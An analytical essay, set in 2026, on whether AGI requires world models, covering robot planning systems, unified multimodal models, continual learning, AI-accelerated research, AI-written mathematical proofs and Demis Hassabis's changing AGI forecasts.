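*CLIFT* (2026) adapts a smaller Gemini Robotics model to a humanoid robot. The action model outputs target angles for the joints of the arms and hands, along with a walking speed and direction. Each output covers the next 1.6 seconds, after which the model takes a new observation and produces another output. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the robot balanced.

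*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the planner adds. The researchers used the same action model for three groups of five simulated tabletop tasks, with 200 trials per task. They also had a real robot put fruit on plates of matching color.

| Set-up | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Fruit placed by the real robot |
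|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action model alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| With a simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| With the best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The planner matters most on long tasks. Letting it reason before answering helped in every group, while replacing a small Gemini model with a much larger one made little difference. The best simulated set-up had an unfair advantage, because it used simulator data to identify which objects were touching and to help judge whether a step had succeeded. The real robot relied on its cameras and still did far better with the planner than without it, though the sample was very small, at 15 pieces of fruit.

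A general-purpose planner isn't enough by itself. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compared ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with the 2025 embodied reasoning model as the planner for long tasks. The failure rate was 44.5% with Flash and 22% with the embodied reasoning model. Most of the difference came from planning mistakes, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. Training on spatial and physical questions evidently taught the model something that ordinary multimodal training at the time had not.

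ER 2 still has trouble judging how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu report that it placed video frames in the correct one of five stages 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is close to what much larger models achieve, and ER 2 runs four times as fast, but an error of about a second can still matter when a cup is nearly full.

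In all of these descriptions, the system tries a step, observes the result and corrects itself, without a model first generating the outcome. Google DeepMind has the components for a system that simulates actions before the robot takes them, since Veo can already predict roughly how well a robot's policy will do. The planner would write several candidate instructions, a video model would simulate each, and the planner would pick the best before the robot moved. The main obstacles are speed and the Veo simulator's difficulty with contact between the gripper and an object.

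### What a stronger language model changes

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complicates this picture because it can control robots without a specialized action model. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 robotics benchmarks and eight real robots. In one set of simulated experiments on the RoboDojo benchmark, the researchers paired it with π0.5, an action model from the company Physical Intelligence.

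| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews movements after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Passing instructions down to π0.5, as Gemini Robotics does, didn't help here, perhaps because π0.5 was too weak at these tasks for better instructions to help. Having GPT-6 Astra review π0.5's movements did help. Software converted each proposed movement into a position for the robot's hand, and GPT-6 Astra accepted, changed or rejected it before the robot moved. To do this well, GPT-6 Astra must have some expectation of what a movement will do. But it doesn't output a prediction that could be compared with the result, so this expectation is a world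 model only in the sense of a hidden representation.

On real robots and without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Its worst failures in simulation were often irreversible. In one, it tipped over a cup early on and spilled the liquid, then set the cup upright and went on pouring, although the task could no longer succeed. Allowing up to ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, because it could try again. Extra attempts can't undo a spill, so a simulator that predicted the spill would help most in such cases.

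Slowness is also a problem. With the larger step limit, an average RoboDojo episode took more than three hours. In a prototype benchmark where the simulated world keeps changing while the model reasons, the model sometimes acted on outdated observations.

### One model for everything

The design Hassabis calls "our plan" would remove the boundary between planner, simulator and controller. The usual way to do this is to turn every kind of data into tokens and train one network on mixed sequences, such as an instruction, a camera image, a movement, the next image, the next movement and so on. The network always learns the same thing:

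P(next token | all earlier tokens)

The network's role then depends on where it is in the sequence. It acts as a world model when it predicts the image that follows a movement, as a policy when it predicts the movement that follows an image, and as an ordinary language model when it continues a sentence. A system like this could write a plan, generate the predicted result, and write a different plan if the result shows the cup falling, all within one context window.

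Google's main step in this direction in 2026 was Gemini Omni, which it announced as a model that can "create anything from any input". The first version, Omni Flash, came out in May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer that takes text, images, sound and video as input and outputs video with sound. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, a later version can also reply in text. It is still optimized for generating video, so it isn't a replacement for Google's main reasoning models.

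Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* claims that the model "reasons about what should happen next". Google's own definition, written by Rivas and colleagues in January, is that a world model simulates the dynamics of an environment, "predicting how they evolve and ...". Omni plausibly meets the first part of this definition, but there is little evidence that it predicts the effects of actions.

Google's example prompts show why. In one, the user asks Omni to edit a video so that when a person touches a mirror, the glass ripples like liquid and the person's arm turns reflective. The user has specified both the action and its effect, but a planner needs to specify only the action and find out the effect. In another, the user asks for a marble rolling fast along a chain-reaction track and leaves the details to the model, which is closer to a prediction. But a viewer can judge only whether the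 video looks right, and in the earlier tests of video models, looking right was weak evidence of getting the physics right.

The model card lists the abilities Google intended to evaluate: generating video from text, images or reference material, editing video, and generating images. Evaluating these abilities doesn't test whether the predicted effect of an action matches the real one. The card also says that Omni Flash has trouble with complex motion and with consistency through a series of edits. Google's published evidence therefore supports calling Omni a media generator that models some physics, but doesn't establish that it could guide a planner.

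Genie 4 does respond to actions, and Google DeepMind built it partly on Omni. That is some evidence that Omni's training is useful for a true world model. But Genie 4 also relies on other Gemini models, so it isn't the single model in Hassabis's plan.

Hassabis sometimes describes something looser than a merger. At the Cannes advertising festival in June 2026, he said that Omni and Veo would eventually feed back into Google's foundation models, and that a complete AGI has to understand the physical world. Feeding back could just mean using one model's videos to train another. A Chinese transcript of his remarks appears in 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). In an undated conversation with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribes, he said that whatever is missing will be "built on top of these foundation models", as Google does with its world models.

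There are two good reasons to keep the parts separate for now. First, training a model to act can damage its other abilities. SIMA 2 lost some of its skill at science and mathematics, and Hu and colleagues give the same problem as one of the main reasons for using a separate planner. Second, an action model has to be fast. Google DeepMind makes a version that runs on the robot itself, for places with no internet connection, and a model large enough to do everything would be hard to fit there. A single model may eventually work better, because knowledge couldn't get lost between separate parts, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

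### Adding text and changing the model

None of these designs by itself provides continual learning. Telling an LLM something new adds text to its context window but doesn't change its parameters. For a simple fact, such as that a kitchen door sticks, a robot's planner can store a note and read it next time. A note isn't enough for learning to tie a knot, because even a good description of the movements doesn't give a beginner the skill.

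Notes can substantially improve a language model's performance without any change to its parameters. Before the tests in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra studied recorded demonstrations and wrote itself a package of instructions, reference movements, pictures and small programs. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the package raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. But a package helped less as the tasks differed more from the demonstrations it was based on. The researchers also froze each package before testing, so nothing that GPT-6 Astra worked out in one attempt carried over to the next.

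Hu and colleagues found a similar limit. Giving their planner a longer record of the current attempt made almost no difference, but giving it a summary of lessons from ten earlier attempts at the same task helped. This fits Hassabis's complaint to Stebbings that long context windows are "a bit brute force", because "you just put everything in them".

The obvious alternative, training the model further after its release, can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Take a tiny model with two parameters, a and b, that predicts a×x + b×y. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 for x = 1, y = 1, with a = 1 and b = 1, and now has to learn to answer 3 for x = 1, y = 0. Training on the new example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because y is 0. The model then gets the new answer right but gives 4 instead of 2 for the old question. Setting a = 3 and b = −1 would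 satisfy both, but training won't find those values unless it includes the old example too.

The same thing happens in robots. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, it became worse at following others, and the success rate of the whole system fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

Hassabis told Stebbings that AI may need a remedy similar to consolidation, the process by which the brain replays the day's memories during sleep and works some of that information into what it already knows. In the example with two parameters, replay would mean training on the old question together with the new one. For a model that took months to train on trillions of tokens, somebody has to decide what to replay, how often, and which of a user's statements should become permanent. Hassabis said the leading laboratories are all working on this, but nobody has quite figured it out.

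Google Research's best-known recent attempt is Nested Learning, from November 2025, which treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In an ordinary LLM, the working state changes with every token and disappears at the end of the conversation, while the parameters stay fixed after training. The researchers' experimental model, Hope, adds blocks of parameters between these two extremes. Some update often as the model reads and others seldom, so the slower blocks can keep older information while the faster ones follow the current text.

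In the researchers' tests, Hope predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than transformers of the same size, and it was good at finding facts buried in long documents. The results are encouraging, but the models had at most about 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests were mostly ordinary language benchmarks. The tests didn't show that a large model could keep learning from its users for months without losing old skills or absorbing false information.

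Google's robots are still far from that goal. Parada reports that the version of the model that runs on the robot can adapt to a new body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This changes the model, but engineers decide when to do it and which examples to use. It is therefore ordinary fine-tuning with less time and data, and the robot doesn't learn from its daily work.

### Planning over months or years

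The longest robot tasks Parada describes last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Hassabis's example of a degree that leads to a better job covers ten years, around a million times longer. In software, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists "multi-week enterprise processes" among the model's intended uses, but doesn't present this as a test result.

An agent could also work on a project for weeks without planning weeks ahead, if it chose a sensible next step each time and never compared where two courses of action would lead. To show long-term planning, it would have to give up something now for a later benefit it had predicted, and change the plan when the prediction turned out wrong.

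Even over a few hours, current systems lose track of what they have already achieved. In one RoboDojo task, GPT-6 Astra had put away a laptop and hung up some headphones. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off their stand, and ran out of steps before hanging them up again. On the benchmark for long navigation tasks, where it had the lowest success rate of all, giving it ten times as many steps helped only a little. The researchers attribute this largely to the difficulty of keeping track of many subgoals.

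The most plausible way to plan over longer periods is with a hierarchy. A language model would plan the years, break them into months and days, and leave steps lasting a few seconds to an action model or a video simulator. Gemini Robotics already connects the bottom levels and revises its instructions when a movement fails. The upper levels need a model of employers, exams and other people's decisions, and neither Genie nor Omni was built for that. An LLM's knowledge of careers might be enough to start with, but researchers have hardly any way to check. Testing a ten-year plan in real life takes ten years, and testing it faster would require a reliable simulator of careers, which nobody has.

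## Could language models reach AGI without a separate world model?

In January, Anthropic and OpenAI had a simpler plan than any of these combinations. They would keep improving language models that reason and write code. If this works, a network might form whatever world model it needs during training, or AI systems might invent the missing part for their developers. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus expect neither outcome, though they disagree with each other about what should replace language models.

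### Models that build their successors

Dario Amodei's case on the Davos panel was mostly about the speed of research. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expects models to become good at coding and AI research, and developers to use them to build the next generation of models, which would speed up the work again. Some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. Amodei guessed that models were six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. A year earlier he had predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he still didn't think that prediction would be far off.

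He conceded that AI can't speed up every part of this loop, and gave chip manufacturing and the time needed to train a model as examples. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much such bottlenecks matter. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half of the work in research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, research goes 5.3 times as fast.

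Amodei's argument is compatible with Hassabis's premise that AGI needs a world model. A system good enough at AI research could build one, so Amodei doesn't have to say in advance what is missing. Hassabis accepted part of this when he said that researchers would have to solve world models if self-improvement fell short. He questioned whether a loop that works for code would work in other fields, and told the panel that nobody knows "the limit of engineering and maths to solve the natural sciences". He also expected AI to affect jobs more slowly. Stellar Moments quotes him telling Bloomberg that, compared with Amodei's five-year forecast, his own view "would be a lot longer".

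### AGI as a milestone already passed

According to Kahn, Sam Altman has said that the world is already beginning to move past AGI towards superintelligence. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that humanity had entered the AGI era. Three days later Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said on a podcast that AGI had arrived, then said there was zero chance that thousands of AI agents could build a company like Nvidia by themselves. People built Nvidia, so Huang can't have meant a system with every human ability.

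OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is a lower standard than Hassabis's, and he insisted on his own definition when he replied to Altman in January. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means, but some of it is factual, because economically valuable work includes physical work such as cooking, nursing and repairing things. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was announcing, couldn't insert a plug when researchers had it control real robots, so the announcement looks early even by OpenAI's definition.

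### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun told an audience in Davos that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy". LeCun's evidence, as Kahn reports it, is that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot. His main argument is that people can plan because they can predict the consequences of their actions, and he can't imagine useful agents without this ability. He thinks current systems can't model cause and effect in this way. In November 2025 he left Meta, partly over its exclusive focus on LLMs, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build AI that learns such models from video.

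The premise about planning is sound, and the theorem on general agents supports a version of it. The claim about LLMs has held up less well, because GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, as the plug example shows. He also said that training "on text only" will never be enough, but no leading laboratory now trains on text alone. In January, Hassabis rejected the phrase "dead end" but agreed with LeCun that something is missing. They differ in practice because Hassabis expects to build on LLMs, while LeCun expects to replace them.

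Marcus, who also wouldn't rely on learning from video, wants explicit symbolic models. These are stored records of things, their properties and their relationships, which a program can inspect and update. Chess is one of his favorite examples. LLMs that could recite the rules still made illegal moves, while even cheap chess programs never do, because they store the position of every piece.

The usual objection to explicit world models is that somebody has to write them. The Cyc project began entering common-sense facts by hand in 1984 and was still far from human common sense decades later. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of its games itself, which suggests a way around this. That supports Marcus's view that explicit models are useful, but weakens his case against LLMs, because an LLM produced the model. The approach has so far worked only in worlds that a short list of rules can describe.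 In January, Hassabis came closest to answering Marcus with his interest in hybrid systems, which is nearer to agreement than to rebuttal.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the most optimistic case for language. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography of Hassabis and a documentary, summarizes it as "compression is intelligence". On this view, language is a compressed description of the world, so a model that predicts the next word exactly must have understood what the words describe. According to the same essay, Hassabis thought language was too poorly "grounded" (too loosely tied to real things) to lead to AGI, and he favored reinforcement learning. DeepMind did not start a large language model until 2020. It aimed for 64 billion parameters, and OpenAI soon released GPT-3 with 175 billion.

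If the essay is right that Hassabis has underestimated language before, that is a reason to discount his present doubts somewhat. But Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the word "exactly". The network trained on planetary orbits made near-perfect predictions without learning Newton's law.

### Anthropic as a natural experiment

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Anthropic builds only coding and language models, which makes the company a useful comparison. If progress towards general ability already required separate work on world models, Anthropic should have fallen behind Google during 2026.

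The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals roughly four months of progress. A week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), also ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, which puts Google's best model no higher than third.

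This is fairly good evidence that a company doesn't yet need a world-model program to lead on general benchmarks, but weaker evidence about AGI. The benchmarks in such indexes mostly test reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code, so a robot's ability to handle a cup barely affects the score. The companies also differ in computing power, data and staff, any of which could outweigh the effect of Genie. Claude accepts images as well as text, so Hassabis's description of Anthropic's models is a simplification.

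Anthropic also provides the best test of Amodei's loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

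So the loop is working to some extent, with people still in it. Amdahl's law gives roughly a doubling if AI greatly speeds up half of the work, though many other combinations would give the same figure. "Well-specified tasks" are jobs with a clear goal and a way to tell whether the system has reached it, and Hassabis expected the loop to do well on such jobs.

A second METR analysis bears on his 50/50 estimate of whether existing methods will be enough. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Next-token prediction evidently still yields gains.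 Better prediction of code doesn't guarantee a better understanding of physical events, such as a cup tipping over, but it makes it harder to argue that LLMs need a new ingredient because existing methods have stopped working.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On the panel, Hassabis distinguished solving existing conjectures from "coming up with the question in the first place". In the months since, AI has solved some of the hardest conjectures in mathematics.

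On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

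A month later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, these are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The formulas differ only in their signs, but for large tables the determinant takes far less computation than the permanent. Written out in full, each formula for a 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Cancellation between plus and minus signs allows a shortcut that computes the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. The permanent has no minus signs, so it lacks this cancellation. VP ≠ VNP means that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent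 in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

These proofs refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat or blend what people have already written. Experts had tried to prove VP ≠ VNP for more than 45 years, so there was no proof to copy. The proofs also refute a general version of the argument that press reports drew from Hassabis's CNBC interview, that LLMs can't make real breakthroughs because they lack a world model. Anthropic released the first of the two proofs, and according to Hassabis it had no separate world model.

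Language models have not yet met Hassabis's test of invention. He set it before these results, so he hasn't raised the standard in response to them. People posed both problems, as well as the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model disproved in papers dated 4 December. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), the papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. These are new mathematical objects, but the model created them to answer a question it had not posed itself.

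But the line between solving and inventing is less sharp than Hassabis makes it sound. A long proof needs intermediate statements that nobody has posed, and the system has to guess which ones are both true and useful. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The three researchers who published it wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The remaining step is to choose a question that other people will find worth years of work. A computer can produce millions of true statements, but mathematicians needed decades to learn how much depended on VP and VNP, so no automatic check can immediately reward a model for producing a deep question.

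### Two versions of the Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test of invention, but reports differ on its details. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程 gives the cutoff as 1901 and the target as Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity.

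The cutoff date changes what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and he was looking for a theory that would join them. A system given those papers would already have the question and would need to find the answer, much as OpenAI's models did with local smoothing. In 1901 nobody had framed the problem in Einstein's way, so a 1901 cutoff is the better test of invention.

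Either version would be hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern LLM trains on, so a failure might show only that the model was too small or was trained on too little text. If the model succeeded, people might suspect that later physics had leaked into the training data.

It is also unclear whether a world model learned from video would help. In June, according to 凤凰网's summary, Hassabis compared Einstein's daydreams about traveling at the speed of light to the simulations an AI might run. But intuitive physics gives the wrong answer at that speed. A model trained on everyday footage would learn that a person walking forward on a moving train moves at the train's speed plus their walking speed. Relativity changes the result by a proportion of roughly v²/c², where v is the speed and c is the speed of light. For a car at 30 meters per second, that is one part in 100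 trillion, which no camera could record. Einstein had to give up an assumption that everyday experience supports, and he did it by reasoning from the equations of electromagnetism.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a drug

Suppose a system's ideas work once in 10,000 tries. In mathematics, it can make 10,000 attempts and have a computer check that each one is correct, which gives it a 63% chance of at least one success. If each idea instead needs a week-long laboratory experiment, running 10,000 of them one after another would take 192 years. And if 1% of bad ideas wrongly pass the experiment, the laboratory would get about 100 false successes for every real one.

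OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much AI agents can achieve when attempts are easy to repeat. In September it published a proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method. That equals about a century of continuous work by a single agent. The proof would not help a robot predict where coffee will go when the robot tips a cup.

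Drug research can't be sped up in the same way. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The Shanghai news site The Paper reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year. That would be about five years of work before the decisive tests can begin, and how long those tests take depends on how fast patients respond.

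A world model in the wide sense would help most here. If a learned model of a cell could rule out most of the bad ideas in advance, so that one in 100 of the remaining candidates worked, the laboratory would have the same 63% chance of success after 100 experiments, or about two years. It would still need experiments, but far fewer. Mathematics doesn't need this help because its rules, like the rules of Go, are already a perfect model of what each step leads to. An LLM that works on proofs can also keep the whole situation in text. With a cell or a kitchen, there is no such perfect model, and an LLM can't keep the whole situation in text.

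An LLM might still learn to make physical predictions from papers and laboratory records, without a separate simulator. The autumn results don't settle whether it can. They show that lacking a physical world model didn't hold LLMs back in a field where physical prediction doesn't matter.

### Hassabis's forecasts after Davos

Hassabis's public forecasts grew steadily shorter over the year.

| Month (2026) | Setting | Forecast | Approximate dates |
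|---|---|---|---|
| January | Davos | 50% by 2030; also five to ten years | 2030, or 2031–2036 |
| April | Interview | A very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May | Magazine profile | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| June | Stanford's business school | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031 |
| October | The Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The April and June forecasts come from The Paper, the May one from Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026), and the October one from Kanchwala. In the October interview, Hassabis said of AGI, "It's soon," and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala warns that outlets disagree about his earlier forecasts, and the overall shift is smaller than it looks. In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away,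 which meant 2028 to 2030, and his October forecast is almost back to that estimate.

His tone changed as well. In May he said the world was in the foothills of the singularity, according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. He repeated the phrase in June, in an on-stage interview with Reed Albergotti at the Cannes advertising festival. Two of his best-known colleagues, John Jumper and Noam Shazeer, had just left, and Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026) reported that Google's shares had fallen by as much as 7% on the news.

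Albergotti asked Hassabis whether the path to AGI would run through text-based models like Anthropic's Mythos, which might soon be able to improve themselves, or whether it needed a multimodal approach. In 凤凰网's Chinese transcript, Hassabis says that Google DeepMind bets on several approaches at once, including scaling, coding and video models. The coverage picked up what he said next, that for a full AGI system "you need to be able to also understand the physical ..." (the English wording is from The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*). He gave robots and assistants on smart glasses as examples, and Albergotti said he would take that as a no.

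凤凰网 reported this as a claim that self-improvement through text and code alone can't achieve AGI. That is fair if the emphasis is on "full", since a system that can't understand its surroundings lacks an ability that people have. But Hassabis didn't say that such a system would fail at science, or that a self-improving model could never acquire the missing understanding. The coverage made a qualified statement sound absolute, as the "dead end" headlines had in January.

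Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August (Fortune, *Demis Hassabis Takes on New Roles at Google Deepmind Amid C-Suite Shake-up*, 10 August 2026). 虎嗅网 reports that the laboratory no longer has a chief executive of its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, took over the laboratory, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. According to 程, Google said that Hassabis would spend more time on AGI strategy and scientific research while continuing to lead Isomorphic. He is now less responsible for selling Gemini, but as Alphabet's chief scientist he still has an interest in how the public sees Google's research.

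Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind described AGI as close when it opened an institute in September to study what should follow.

### Did he drop the premise or move the date?

Hassabis's statements since January suggest that he has changed only his predicted date for AGI. In Cannes in June, he still tied AGI to an understanding of the physical world and described simulation as a planning tool that lets a system "try out many things in theory and then select the best path", as AlphaGo did. In the interview with Harry Stebbings that Versolexis transcribes, he said he keeps his demanding definition of AGI because the human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. The October reports repeat that definition.

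Those reports don't mention world models. Kanchwala, 程 and The Paper cover timing, drug discovery and his view that bad regulation is worse than none, and the first two also describe the Einstein test. The omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, since reporters seldom ask about simulators. His last clear public statement on the subject is therefore the one from June.

The shorter forecast is harder to reconcile with his claim that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs. Researchers have worked on hierarchical planning since the mid-1970s, and two to three years is a short time to discover a solution, build it into a large model and make it reliable. He would need a reason to expect faster progress than before.

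AI's contribution to research could be that reason. In January he predicted AGI in five to ten years. By October, about nine months later, that left a little over four to a little over nine years. If research now goes twice as fast, the remaining time is two to four and a half years, and his October forecast is at the early end of that range. He hasn't published any such calculation, and METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks at a rival company, so it may not hold for the problems on his list. But a speedup like this would let him bring the date forward while keeping every item on the list. He might also think that Google's video and language models are merging faster than he expected.

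Hassabis has come closer to Amodei on timing than on what counts as AGI. In October, he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, seven weeks after Brockman had announced its arrival. He thereby implied that GPT-6 Astra, which could solve unfamiliar games and work on research problems, did not yet qualify.
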